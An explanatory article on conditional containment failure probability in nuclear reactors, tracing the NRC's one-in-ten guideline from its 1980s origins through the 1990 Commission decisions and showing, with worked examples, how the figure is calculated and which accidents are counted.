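# Conditional containment failure probability and the balance between preventing and mitigating accidents

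## What is conditional containment failure probability?

Conditional containment failure probability (CCFP) is the probability that a nuclear reactor's containment fails, given that an accident has damaged the reactor's core. The containment is the leak-tight structure around the reactor, together with its cooling and venting systems, and is built to hold radioactive material after an accident. A CCFP of 0.1 means that the containment would fail, on average, in one of every ten accidents that damage the core.

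The measure is best known for its use in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, accepted a guideline of about one in ten for new designs in 1990. Regulators consider the measure alongside the more familiar core damage frequency, which is how often they expect core damage to occur.

### From loss of cooling to a release

Most power reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel, which is made of uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin zirconium alloy tubes called cladding. When a reactor shuts down, the chain reaction stops within seconds, but the radioactive fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat starts at roughly 6 or 7 percent of full power and falls below 1 percent within a day. A large reactor still produces more than ten megawatts of heat at that point, so the fuel needs cooling long after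 shutdown.

If cooling stops because a pipe breaks or the pumps lose power, the water boils away until the top of the fuel is surrounded by steam, which removes heat poorly. The cladding swells and bursts. Its hot zirconium then reacts with the steam, producing hydrogen and more heat. If nobody restores cooling, the fuel melts and may eventually penetrate the steel vessel that holds it.

Core damage begins well before that last stage. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide written for the NRC, describes it as uncovery and overheating that has gone far enough for severe fuel damage to be expected, in enough of the core to harm people off site if the radioactive material escaped. Core melt comes later and is worse. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about 40 minutes passed between the first fuel damage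 and the first melting, and about 80 more before fuel moved on a large scale. Some risk studies ignore this gap and in effect assume that an accident bad enough to damage the core will melt it before anyone can stop it. Analysts have also defined the start of core damage differently. In a 1990 study of five plants, the NRC counted core damage in a pressurized-water reactor once the water fell to the top of the fuel, but in a boiling-water reactor only once it had fallen to two feet above the bottom of the fuel. These choices affect CCFP because a looser definition of core damage includes milder accidents, which a containment is more likely to survive.

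Three successive barriers separate the radioactive material from the public. The first is the fuel itself, made up of pellets and cladding. The second is the coolant boundary: the reactor vessel, the pipes attached to it and, in a pressurized-water reactor, the thousands of thin tubes through which heat passes from the reactor's water to make steam. The third is the containment. Core damage means that the fuel barrier has largely been lost. The coolant boundary has often been lost too, because a broken pipe may have started the accident or relief valves may have let steam out of the vessel. In many accidents, the containment is therefore the only barrier left.

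Engineers sort a plant's safeguards by where they act in this chain. Preventive safeguards protect the core from damage, and include shutdown systems, emergency pumps, backup diesel generators and trained operators. Mitigating safeguards limit the harm if the core is damaged. They include the containment, the sprays and coolers that lower its pressure, the valves that close off pipes through its wall, and devices that burn off hydrogen before it builds up. Evacuation is also mitigation in the broad sense, but CCFP does not measure its effect.

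The division between preventing and mitigating accidents is older than any of the numbers attached to it. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, the Atomic Energy Commission (the NRC's predecessor) told Congress in 1956 that public safety depended on three factors. Designers had to recognize all the accidents that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, reduce the probability of those accidents to "an acceptable minimum", and protect the public through containment and isolation if one happened.

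### The measures and how they fit together

The numbers come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of a whole plant with which analysts try to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They list accident sequences, each one a path from an initiating fault through successive failures to an end state, and estimate the frequency of each. A Level 1 PRA stops at the condition of the core. A Level 2 PRA continues to the release of radioactive material from the plant, and a Level 3 PRA to the effects off site. Four measures matter here:

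- Core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of core damage events per reactor per year. It is the measure of prevention.
- Large release frequency (LRF) is the expected number of large radioactive releases per reactor per year, at any time after the accident begins.
- Large early release frequency (LERF) is the same for large releases that come before emergency services can protect people nearby.
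- CCFP is the probability that containment fails given core damage. It is the measure of mitigation, and the only one of the four that is a probability and not a frequency.

A frequency here is an average rate, so a CDF of 1 in 10,000 per year does not mean that the plant will suffer core damage at regular 10,000-year intervals. For values this small, the frequency is practically equal to the probability of the event in any given year.

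LRF covers all large releases, while LERF covers only early ones. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, evacuation began about 6 hours into the accident, and the first release from Unit 1 came at about 15 hours. Siu and colleagues therefore treat the 1986 Chernobyl accident as the only large early release so far.

For operating US plants, they found CDF estimates from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per year, with a mean of about 5 in 100,000. LERF estimates had a mean of about 4 in a million per year. Dividing the second mean by the first gives roughly 0.08, or one large early release for every twelve or so core damage events. This quotient gives a sense of scale, but it is not a CCFP, because the two means come from different sets of reactors and LERF leaves out late releases. These measures are also not legal limits in themselves. White (2024) notes in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics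 for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* that the NRC had consistently used such numbers to inform its decisions, not as requirements.

The word "conditional" in CCFP matters because whatever disabled the core's cooling may also have disabled the containment's systems. A containment that would almost certainly hold with those systems working may therefore do much worse after core damage. A total loss of electric power, for example, can stop the pumps that serve both the core and the containment. A single event or flaw that defeats several safeguards at once is called a common cause. In other accidents, the fault that drains the core also opens a path out of the containment. In its 2013 glossary of risk terms, the NRC describes one in which high-pressure reactor coolant breaks into a low-pressure system that runs partly outside the containment. The core loses water, and radioactive material can escape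 through the same pipe while the building remains intact. Engineers call such a path containment bypass. An analyst who estimated the containment's reliability as if core damage were an unrelated event would miss all of these cases.

The NRC also uses the term for narrower figures, such as the probability of containment failure given one particular type of accident. Without a qualifier, CCFP usually means the figure for the whole plant.

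A simple identity connects the measures:

LRF = CDF × CCFP

If large releases come only from core damage, LRF equals CDF multiplied by the probability of a large release given core damage. That probability is the CCFP, the probability that containment fails given core damage, multiplied by the probability that the release is large once containment has failed. LRF therefore equals CDF × CCFP only if every counted containment failure leads to a large release and no large release occurs without a failure, so bypass must be counted as a failure. If only half of the counted failures led to large releases, CDF × CCFP would be twice the true LRF.

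Whether the condition is met depends on the definition of "large", and the NRC's commissioners have never approved a formal one. According to the NRC glossary, the definitions the agency's staff considered included a release that would cause one or more early deaths, and any release from an event with severe core damage, a failed coolant boundary and early containment failure. Under the second definition, an early containment failure in such an accident counts as a large release almost by definition, so the condition is nearly always met. Other countries have chosen a fixed quantity. Siu and colleagues report that Finland and Canada set the threshold at 100 terabecquerels of cesium-137, a long-lived fission product. The Fukushima accident released an estimated 110 times as much. Under a fixed threshold, a containment could leak badly enough to count as failed without the release counting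 as large.

### Two designs with the same release frequency

Two hypothetical reactor designs satisfy the condition. Both have an LRF of 1 in a million per year, the figure the NRC gave as a general guideline for large releases in its 1986 safety goal policy.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| CDF, per reactor per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| CCFP | 0.01 | 1 |
| LRF, per reactor per year | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
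| Expected core damage events, 100 reactors over 40 years | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Expected large releases, 100 reactors over 40 years | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Design A has a core that is fairly easy to damage by modern standards, but its containment holds in 99 out of 100 core damage accidents. Design B's core is almost never damaged, but whenever it is, the containment fails to prevent a large release.

Both CDFs are plausible. A's is at the upper end of the range that Siu and colleagues give for operating US plants, and B's is within their range for new designs, about 4 in 100 million to 2 in a million. B's CCFP of 1 is an extreme value, chosen to make the contrast clear.

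If a country ran 100 reactors for 40 years, the chance of at least one core damage accident would be about 1 in 3 with Design A and about 1 in 250 with Design B. The expected number of large releases would be the same for both designs, so a regulator whose only criterion was a limit on releases could not tell them apart.

One can reasonably argue that designers should be free to choose how they reach 1 in a million. The release is what harms people outside the plant, so if the two reactors' releases are similar in size, someone living next to either reactor runs the same risk.

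### Defense in depth

The main reason to doubt this is defense in depth, the use of successive safeguards so that safety does not depend on any one of them. Regulators relied on this principle long before they could calculate a CDF. According to the NRC history, nobody in the 1950s had enough operating experience or the analytical methods to estimate the probabilities of reactor accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission instead made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about certain hypothetical accidents and asked for several layers of protection. The first comprehensive PRA of nuclear power plants, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, appeared only in 1975.

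Even a good PRA leaves a need for the principle, because the numbers are uncertain, partly in ways that analysts cannot quantify. In most of the older full-scope studies that Siu and colleagues reviewed, the high estimate of CDF (the 95th percentile) was close to ten times the low one (the 5th percentile) or more. Those ranges typically reflected only uncertainty about inputs such as failure rates. They left out errors in the models and accidents outside the studies' scope, such as sabotage or failures due to aging.

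Such gaps affect designs A and B differently. Suppose the analysts of both plants overlooked a class of accidents that has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of damaging the core, and each containment is as likely to fail in these accidents as in the modeled ones. B's true LRF is then 11 in a million per year, eleven times the estimate. A's is 1.1 in a million, only 10% above the estimate, because its containment would prevent most of the large releases from the overlooked accidents.

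This advantage disappears if the overlooked accidents share a common cause that also makes A's containment fail. A's low LRF also depends on a CCFP of 0.01, which may be too optimistic. If the real value were 0.1, A would have large releases ten times as often as claimed, whereas B's CCFP is already 1 and cannot be higher than assumed. Defense in depth is a reason to want a second safeguard, but it does not by itself determine how strong that safeguard has to be compared with the first.

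The NRC's commissioners nevertheless chose to consider both. In 1990 they allowed their staff to split the guideline for large releases into separate objectives for core damage and containment performance, to achieve what they called a "multi-barrier defense-in-depth balance". Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the agency, supported a CDF of at most 1 in 10,000 per year and a CCFP of at most 0.1. According to the NRC history, the committee argued that the two limits together could help ensure that no plant had "great core protection but marginal containment performance". Design B fits that description, since it clearly fails the CCFP limit even though its core is a hundred times less likely to be damaged than Design A's. Design A just meets the CDF limit and easily meets the CCFP limit.

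So the two designs give the public the same calculated protection from a large release, but only one would pass the committee's test. Should a regulator care about the difference between them?

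## Where did the one-in-ten guideline come from, and how binding is it?

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) argued in October 1980 that a regulator should care about containment performance, ten years before the NRC's commissioners accepted a numerical guideline for it. The committee's proposal followed from the accident at Three Mile Island. Within two months of the accident, in May 1979, the committee had advised the NRC to set numerical safety goals, and the commissioners encouraged it to develop the idea.

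Earlier suggestions had used a single figure. In 1976 the committee had proposed that an accident as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner should have a frequency of 1 in a million per reactor per year. The 1980 proposal instead set limits on a series of increasingly severe "hazard states" in the plant. According to the NRC history, one of these was large-scale melting of the fuel, with a goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Another was a large off-site release. The committee limited the probability of this release assuming the fuel had already melted, which is in effect a limit on CCFP.

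The committee's reason was that it doubted anyone could demonstrate, with very high confidence, a melt frequency much below 1 in 10,000 per year. Sabotage, earthquakes and combinations of failures were too hard to analyze. A designer who claimed a frequency of 1 in 10 million therefore couldn't conclude that the containment hardly mattered, because it had to provide the protection that prevention couldn't be shown to provide.

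Not everyone in the industry agreed. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed its own goals, which included a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year on serious core damage but no limit on containment failure. The forum argued that limiting core damage would prevent "undue emphasis on mitigation". Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organization, thought that owners already had strong financial reasons to protect their plants, often stronger than any safety rule would give them. He wanted the NRC to set design criteria for measures that protect the public but not the plant, naming remote siting and containment. Starr did not ask for a CCFP limit, but his point supports one, because an owner whose core has melted has lost the reactor whether or not the containment holds.

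### Safety goals without a containment number

The commissioners at first took up only half of the committee's idea. In their 1983 policy statement, issued for a two-year trial, they said that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per year. They gave no figure for containment but promised to keep emphasizing containment, siting in less populated areas and emergency planning. They also told their staff not to use the goals in licensing during the trial. In July 1985 the ACRS replied that the statement might not give enough weight to defense in depth, and asked for a containment performance objective.

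The final statement of August 1986 instead dropped even the core melt figure. The commissioners kept two qualitative goals, supported by two numerical health objectives. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

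The only figure for the plant itself was the LRF of 1 in a million per year. The ACRS had suggested it that April, and the commissioners proposed it for their staff to examine. They linked it to a mitigation philosophy that required "reliable performance" from the containment. But a limit on releases can't enforce reliable containment performance, because it doesn't distinguish between Design A and Design B.

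The ACRS tried again in May 1987, in a letter on how to put the policy into practice. It arranged the goals in levels, from general statements down to performance objectives that the staff could apply to particular regulations. One objective was a mean core melt frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year for all but a few existing plants. Another was, as a minimum, a probability below one in ten of a large release across all core melt scenarios. The NRC later accepted the one-in-ten figure. In the passage that the NRC history reproduces, the committee recommends this figure without deriving it. The commissioners supported the committee's advice in November 1987 and told their staff to write a new plan.

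### The staff reverse themselves

The NRC's staff submit policy questions to the commissioners in numbered papers with the prefix SECY, and the commissioners answer by memorandum. In March 1989 the staff sent them the new plan, SECY-89-102, which kept most of the committee's levels. For future plants, the staff proposed a CDF below 1 in 100,000 per year and an LRF below 1 in a million per year, but they rejected a separate criterion for containment performance.

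Within months, staff reviewing new reactors proposed such a criterion in their draft evaluation of one chapter of an EPRI document. EPRI was compiling the document to set requirements for the next generation of US plants. General Electric (GE) had also applied for certification of its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR). Both the document and the application concerned "evolutionary" designs, meaning improved versions of reactors already in service.

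In *Draft Safety Evaluation Report on Chapter 5 of the Advanced Light Water Reactor Requirements Document*, Chilk (1989), the Commission's secretary, told the staff on 24 August 1989 that their proposal appeared to be "directly at odds" with SECY-89-102. The commissioners had already asked for an explanation on 31 July, after a meeting about the ABWR. They allowed the staff to send the draft to EPRI, provided the staff made clear in it that the Commission had not yet reached a conclusion. They also listed containment performance among four questions they wanted to decide before the staff gave the industry a final position.

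The two groups' different tasks help explain the reversal. SECY-89-102 was a plan for judging the NRC's regulations as a whole, which a general limit on releases could serve, while the reviewers had to decide whether a particular containment was good enough. GE had also made the step easier by committing to a CCFP below one in ten for the ABWR, so the staff were partly adopting a target that an applicant had already accepted.

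### The argument of January 1990

The explanation came on 12 January 1990 in SECY-90-016, *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor (LWR) Certification Issues* (Taylor, 1990). In it, the NRC's executive director for operations asked the commissioners to settle 15 issues about the new designs, including hydrogen control, fire protection and containment performance.

Taylor argued for a containment criterion because he thought estimates of very low accident frequencies, around 1 in a million per year, were weak. Analysts had too little data on common-cause failures, struggled to quantify human error, and couldn't be sure that they had listed every accident sequence or understood how a melting core behaves. He therefore appealed to defense in depth, arguing that the containment should be a reliable barrier in its own right and that some criterion was needed to keep prevention and mitigation in balance.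 EPRI objected that such a criterion could itself distort the balance of a design.

This is a reason to have a number, but not a reason to choose any particular one. The staff's only remark on the size of the figure was that accidents able to challenge the containment were already improbable. That is a reason not to demand near perfection, but it would support 0.05 or 0.2 about as well as 0.1. The choice of 0.1 was arithmetically convenient, because the staff's CDF target for new plants was 1 in 100,000 per year, and one-tenth of that is the release guideline of 1 in a million per year.

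The same doubts about PRA also weakened the case for a calculated target, since CCFP comes out of the very models that Taylor distrusted. He therefore offered a choice. The staff would accept a CCFP of 0.1 or a "deterministic" goal that gave comparable protection. A deterministic goal is one that engineers check by analyzing specified accidents, without estimating how probable they are. The staff's version had two parts:

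- For at least 24 hours after core damage begins, the stresses in the containment must stay within the limits called Service Level C in the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The code intends these limits for rare emergency loads, which may leave a steel structure in need of repair but should not rupture it.
- After 24 hours, the containment must continue to prevent an uncontrolled release of fission products.

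The staff chose 24 hours because they reasoned that by then the radioactive material still airborne in the containment, mainly noble gases and iodine, would have decayed enough for operators to vent it without exceeding the dose guidelines in the NRC's siting rules, 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. During the first 24 hours, the containment should hold as far as practicable through its own strength and other passive features, without pumps or operator action. After that, operators could release gas through a controlled, elevated vent to keep the pressure from bursting the containment. Alternatively, the designer could provide another way to remove heat, or rely on repairing the normal one if there was enough time, such as 48 hours.

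"Comparable protection" was a judgment, and the two tests can disagree. CCFP is an average over all core damage sequences, so a containment that fails within an hour in a few rare sequences can still pass. The 24-hour test is applied to each chosen accident separately, regardless of how often it happens. A stress calculation also can't reveal a bypass, because the building may be under little strain. Taylor dealt with bypass separately and called for a special effort to eliminate such sequences or make them less likely.

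### What the commissioners decided in June 1990

The commissioners gave two answers that June. The first, on 15 June, was to SECY-89-102, the plan without a containment criterion. Chilk (1990), in *Implementation of the Safety Goals*, recorded that they had "no objection" to a CCFP objective of 0.1 for the evolutionary design, applied as the memorandum described. This is weaker than an endorsement, and it came with several conditions.

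The NRC's commissioners did not want the objective to be so strict that it became "a de facto new 'Large Release Guideline'". The frequency of large releases equals the frequency of core damage multiplied by the conditional containment failure probability. If the NRC held a design to a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year and a conditional containment failure probability of 0.01, it would in effect limit large releases to 1 in 10 million per year, ten times stricter than the published guideline. The commissioners wanted any subsidiary targets to divide up the existing guideline without tightening it.

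They also said that a CCFP objective must not discourage designers from putting more effort into prevention, and asked the staff to write guidance and a uniform method to ensure this. The worry is that better prevention can make CCFP look worse, because it lowers the core damage frequency in the ratio's denominator. They told the staff to be ready to consider a deterministic objective in place of CCFP if someone proposed one, and to accept it if it was workable.

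Under the memorandum, the subsidiary objectives "are not to be imposed as requirements themselves", though they might be useful as a basis for guidance. The commissioners ruled out requirements because they thought PRA results were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. They called a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" and applauded the industry for aiming ten times lower, but said that the NRC would likewise not turn the industry's design objectives into new requirements.

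The memorandum is less clear about which reactors the figure applied to. The "no objection" covers evolutionary designs, but Chilk also recorded the commissioners' view that current and future reactors of the same class should have the same subsidiary objectives. Different classes could have different objectives, for example where a gas-cooled or liquid-metal-cooled reactor relied on something other than a conventional containment.

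The Commission answered SECY-90-016 on 26 June. Two years later, Taylor (1992) summarized the answer for the commissioners in *The Containment Performance Goal, External Events Sequences, and the Definition of Containment Failure*. They had approved a CCFP of 0.1 "as a basis for establishing regulatory guidance" for the evolutionary designs. They repeated that the NRC should not impose it as a requirement and that its use should not discourage prevention. They were more guarded about the deterministic alternative than their staff had hoped. According to Taylor, applicants could propose suitable alternatives with comparable mitigation, but the staff had to bring each one back to the Commission.

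In SECY-90-016, Taylor passed on a warning from the NRC's lawyers that if the staff could ask for more than the regulations required, other parties to a certification might claim the same right. The traditional remedy was to write a rule, but the staff preferred to settle severe accident questions design by design, and the one-in-ten figure remained a guideline.

### Passive reactors

The next designs, which the industry called passive reactors, relied on gravity, natural circulation and stored water to cool the core, with little need for pumps or electric power. The leading examples were Westinghouse's AP600 and GE's Simplified Boiling Water Reactor. In April 1993 the staff set out their position on these designs in SECY-93-087, which covered 42 issues. The paper remained in use for many years, and in 2010 the NRC emailed a copy to the company planning new reactors at Comanche Peak in Texas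 (Ward, 2010, *2010-10-01 Request for Clarifying Conf Call*).

By 1993 the staff believed that the ABWR met the 0.1 CCFP goal for accidents that start inside the plant, and they expected System 80+, an evolutionary design from Combustion Engineering, to meet it too. But the reviews had shown that as designers eliminate the more frequent accidents, the ones that remain are rarer and stranger, and it becomes less clear how a containment would perform in them. Analysts also disagreed about whether water could cool molten fuel on the containment floor, and the assumption they chose could change the calculated CCFP a good deal. The vendors had therefore added deterministic analyses to their CCFP calculations. The staff still thought that CCFP had kept prevention and mitigation in balance for the evolutionary designs, but they recommended the 24-hour goal for passive reactors.

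In a letter of August 1992, the ACRS criticized the staff's earlier drafts for lacking an adequate technical position on containments for passive reactors. It wanted the NRC to use CCFP to develop its own requirements, rather than just pass the figure on to applicants. This would have given the number a firmer role, because the agency would have worked out what a containment needed to meet the one-in-ten figure and written that into its rules. The staff were also considering a binding rule on severe accidents, and in September 1992 the commissioners told them to publish three possible versions for comment.

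The wording of the 24-hour goal loosened slightly between the two papers. In 1990 the containment had to hold for "a minimum period of 24 hours". In the paper that Ward circulated, it has to hold for "approximately 24 hours" and only "under the more likely severe accident challenges". The second phrase means somebody has to judge which accidents are likely enough to count, although the test was supposed to avoid judgments about probability. The commissioners approved the goal for passive reactors in July 1993.

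### The guideline outlives the definition of a large release

The commissioners had allowed a CCFP objective as a way of dividing up the large release guideline. This presumed that the NRC could define a large release. In SECY-89-102 the staff had proposed defining it as any release that could cause an early death off site. In June 1990 the commissioners asked for a definition that depended only on the release, so that an analyst wouldn't need to know the local weather or how many people lived nearby.

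Six months later, Taylor (1990), in *Formulation of a Large Release Definition and Supporting Rationale*, proposed two possible definitions of a large release. One depended on early failure or significant bypass of the containment. The other was a fixed quantity of radioactive material, large enough to cause one or more early deaths at a representative site.

The Surry plant in Virginia shows why the staff preferred a fixed quantity. In a draft of the NRC's five-plant risk study, Surry was well within the health objectives. Its frequency of core melt with early containment failure was 3 in 10 million per year, below the guideline of 1 in a million, but its frequency of core melt with containment bypass was 5 in a million. Whether Surry passed would therefore have depended on which bypasses the NRC considered "significant". Taylor pointed out that "early" was just as ambiguous, since the time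 could be measured from the beginning of the accident, the first damage to the core or the failure of the vessel.

He expected the work on a fixed quantity to take about six months, but it took more than two years and failed. According to the NRC history, the staff reported in SECY-93-138 in May 1993 that a large release frequency of 1 in a million per year would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, however they defined a large release. The staff asked to stop the work, the ACRS supported them, and the commissioners agreed that June.

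The NRC kept the targets for core damage and containment but gave up defining the release they were meant to control. This made the one-in-ten figure more important in practice, because it no longer had a well-defined limit above it. It also removed part of the figure's justification, because without an agreed definition of a large release, nobody could properly check whether a CCFP of 0.1 tightened the release guideline, which was the first thing the commissioners had told their staff to avoid.

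### One in ten at existing plants

The figure soon spread beyond new designs. One of the NRC's main worries about existing pressurized-water reactors was direct containment heating. If the reactor vessel fails at high pressure, escaping steam can blow molten fuel into the containment. The debris heats the air and reacts with steam to form hydrogen, which may burn. The pressure can rise fast enough to break the containment early in the accident, when a release would be most dangerous.

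The NRC asked Sandia National Laboratories to settle the question plant by plant. In *Resolution of the Direct Containment Heating Issue for All Westinghouse Plants* (1996), Pilch, Allen and Klamerus covered 41 plants with large dry or subatmospheric containments. They considered the issue resolved for a plant if its CCFP was below 0.1. To save effort, they began with a stricter screening test of 0.01, and only a plant that failed it would have needed a more detailed analysis. For each plant, they calculated the range of pressures the heating could produce and compared it with the estimated strength of the containment. All 41 plants came out below 0.01, so the issue was resolved for them without the detailed analysis.

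The study didn't cover Westinghouse plants with ice condenser containments, which use large beds of ice to absorb steam, and left them to later work. Its CCFP was also narrower than the one in the 1990 decisions, because it covered only a few severe versions of one type of accident. Allen and Klamerus did not reduce it to allow for the chance that the vessel would fail at low pressure. An earlier study of Surry had estimated the probability of high pressure at about 0.08 in accidents that began with a total loss of power, if nobody restored power or intervened. Leaving this factor out made the test harder to pass. But passing it for one type of accident doesn't establish that a plant's overall CCFP is below 0.1, because bypass and other failures also contribute to the total.

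The NRC uses a similar figure to help decide when it may demand changes at operating plants. Under its backfit rule, improvements beyond what adequate protection requires must substantially increase safety and justify their cost. The agency's 1995 guidelines use the expected reduction in CDF as a first screen. According to the NRC history, they call for greater staff attention where the conditional probability of early containment failure or bypass is above 0.1. Exceeding 0.1 doesn't put a plant in violation, but it makes a proposed improvement more likely to go forward to a full cost-benefit analysis.

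### Its standing today

The one-in-ten figure has never become a legal limit, so a new design with a CCFP of 0.15 would not break any regulation by exceeding it. The figure appears in the Standard Review Plan, the manual that NRC staff follow when they examine applications. In 1990 the two containment goals were alternatives, but the plan's chapter on severe accidents, which the agency last revised in 2015, directs reviewers to compare a new design with both. The containment should stay intact for about 24 hours in the more likely severe accidents, and CCFP should be below approximately 0.1 for all the core damage sequences in the PRA taken together.

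Guidance of this kind can still affect a reactor's design. In GE's calculations, the ABWR met the 0.1 goal only with a vent to relieve containment pressure. GE included the vent, although EPRI disliked the feature in principle. The NRC certifies a standard design by issuing a rule, so equipment added to meet a voluntary target can end up in a binding document, even though the 0.1 target itself does not. The NRC's lawyers noted in SECY-93-087 that even the commissioners' approval of such positions was tentative until the agency had certified the design.

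In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale by November 2026. The order doesn't mention CCFP. New regulations alone would not repeal the one-in-ten guideline, because it was never in the old ones. The NRC could drop or change it by rewriting the review plan, or the commissioners could withdraw their June 1990 approval, and neither step would require amending a rule.

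## How is the number worked out, and what counts as failure?

To compare a design with the one-in-ten guideline, an analyst needs two figures for every accident sequence in the plant's PRA: how often the sequence damages the core, and how likely the containment is to fail when it does. CCFP is the average of the failure probabilities, with each sequence weighted by its frequency:

CCFP = (f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ) / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

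Here f₁ is the frequency of sequence 1, p₁ is the probability that the containment fails in that sequence, and so on for all n sequences. The numerator is how often core damage and containment failure happen together, and the denominator is the CDF.

Suppose a reactor has only two possible accident sequences. In one, the pumps fail and the core overheats inside a closed containment. This happens 9 times in a million years, and the containment fails in 2 percent of cases. In the other, a pipe breaks outside the containment. The core drains and radioactive material escapes through the break. This bypass happens 0.5 times in a million years and counts as a containment failure every time.

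| | Core damage events per million years | Probability of containment failure | Containment failures per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump failure | 9 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Bypass | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | | 0.68 |

The CCFP is 0.68 divided by 9.5, or about 0.07, so the reactor meets the guideline. An unweighted average of 0.02 and 1 would give 0.51, because it treats the bypass and the pump failure as equally common.

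The bypass causes only about 5 percent of the core damage but nearly three-quarters of the containment failures, so stronger walls would not help much. Even if the containment never failed after a pump failure, the CCFP would only fall to 0.05. If the bypass frequency were 0.8 events per million years instead of 0.5, the CCFP would be exactly 0.1, and analysts can rarely estimate such rare events precisely enough to tell the two frequencies apart.

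### How containments fail

NRC's *An Approach for Estimating the Frequencies of Various Containment Failure Modes* (2004), a guide by analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory, distinguishes four main kinds of failure:

- Early rupture: the structure breaks before, during or soon after the failure of the reactor vessel, usually within a few hours of the start of core damage.
- Late overpressure: pressure builds up gradually, typically because nothing is removing heat, and the structure breaks several hours or more after the vessel fails.
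- Failure to isolate: valves that should close off the pipes through the containment wall stay open, or the containment already had a leak that nobody can close.
- Bypass: radioactive material escapes around the containment, through a connected low-pressure system or broken steam generator tubes.

In some accident sequences, the containment fails before the core is damaged. If a plant loses the systems that remove heat from the containment, rising pressure may break the structure while the core is still intact, and core damage may follow. The containment is then already open when the core starts releasing radioactive material, so the analyst sets the failure probability for that sequence to 1.

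### A shortcut for assigning the probabilities

In a full Level 2 PRA, analysts work out each failure probability by modeling how accidents would develop in that particular plant. The Brookhaven guide offers a quicker method for owners who have only a Level 1 PRA, which stops at core damage. The analyst takes each core damage sequence through a series of yes-or-no questions. For a pressurized-water reactor with a large containment, these are:

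1. Is the containment closed at the start, with no path around it?
2. Is the pressure in the reactor's coolant system low?
3. Do the operators restore cooling before the core melts through the vessel?
4. Do the steam generator tubes hold?
5. Does the containment survive the failure of the vessel?
6. Do people nearby have time to leave before the release?

Analysts can answer most of these questions from the Level 1 PRA and some extra analysis. For whether the containment survives, the guide gives standard failure probabilities that depend on the type of containment and the conditions when the vessel fails.

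| Containment | Lowest assigned probability of early failure | Highest assigned probability of early failure |
|---|---|---|
| Large dry | 0.01, at low reactor pressure | 0.05, at high pressure |
| Ice condenser, after a total loss of AC power | 0.97, at low pressure | 1.0, at high pressure |
| Mark I | 0.01, at low pressure with water on the floor | 1.0, with no water on the floor |
| Mark II | 0.01, at low pressure with water on the floor | 0.3, at high pressure |
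| Mark III | 0.01, at low pressure with hydrogen igniters working | 0.2, in all other cases |

Mark I, II and III containments house boiling-water reactors and use a pool of water to condense steam. The floor in the table is the one beneath the reactor vessel, where water can cool the molten fuel. For ice condensers, the table gives the guide's initial screening values, but estimates for individual plants went as low as 0.2 at low pressure.

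NRC's contractors set their probabilities high enough to cover most plants of each type, and called them "somewhat bounding". An owner who can justify a lower figure may use it. For a large dry containment at high pressure, the contractors chose 0.05, although the Sandia study of Westinghouse plants had found a probability below 0.01 for direct containment heating. The 0.05 also had to cover other threats, such as steam explosions.

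The method can reproduce the 2 percent figure for the two-sequence reactor. Suppose that 6 of the 9 pump failures leave the reactor at low pressure and 3 leave it at high pressure, and that nobody stops the core from melting through the vessel. A large dry containment then fails in (6 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.05) / 9, or about 2 percent, of cases. With the same accidents and pressures, a Mark I containment would fail in about 21 percent of cases with water on the floor and in every case without it.

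The Brookhaven analysts designed the method to estimate LERF, so it leaves out most late failures. Dividing its result by the CDF may therefore give a figure well below the CCFP. The method is also only a screening tool. If the estimated LERF is about a tenth of the NRC's acceptance guideline or less, the owner needs no further analysis. Otherwise, a more detailed analysis may be necessary.

### Which accidents count

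GE's one-in-ten commitment for the ABWR applied to an average "weighted over credible core damage sequences", as Taylor recorded in 1990. Combustion Engineering expected its System 80+ to meet the same goal, but it spelled out what "credible" meant and added a definition of failure:

- Only sequences more frequent than 1 in a million per year would count.
- External events that damage the core and break the containment at the same time, as a severe earthquake might, would not count if they were rarer than 1 in 100,000 per year.
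- The containment would have failed only if the release after core damage gave a dose above 25 rem beyond half a mile from the reactor.

These rules exclude the bypass in the two-sequence reactor from the calculation, because 0.5 in a million is below the cutoff. Only the pump failure remains, so the CCFP falls from 0.07 to 0.02 without any change to the plant.

A frequency cutoff is especially likely to remove bypasses, because designers work hard to make them rare. In the ABWR, at least two malfunctions must occur before the reactor's full pressure can reach a low-pressure pipe. Which accidents the cutoff removes also depends on how finely the analysts divide them up. If they split the pump failure into ten variants of 0.9 in a million each, every variant would fall below the cutoff, leaving nothing to average. The same would happen at any new reactor whose total CDF was below 1 in a million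 per year.

The rule on external events can matter even more. Suppose an earthquake that destroys both the core cooling and the containment happens 5 times in a million years at the same site, which is too often for the general cutoff to exclude it. With the bypass already excluded, counting the earthquake would raise the CCFP from 0.02 to 0.37. The external events rule excludes the earthquake, so the CCFP stays at 0.02.

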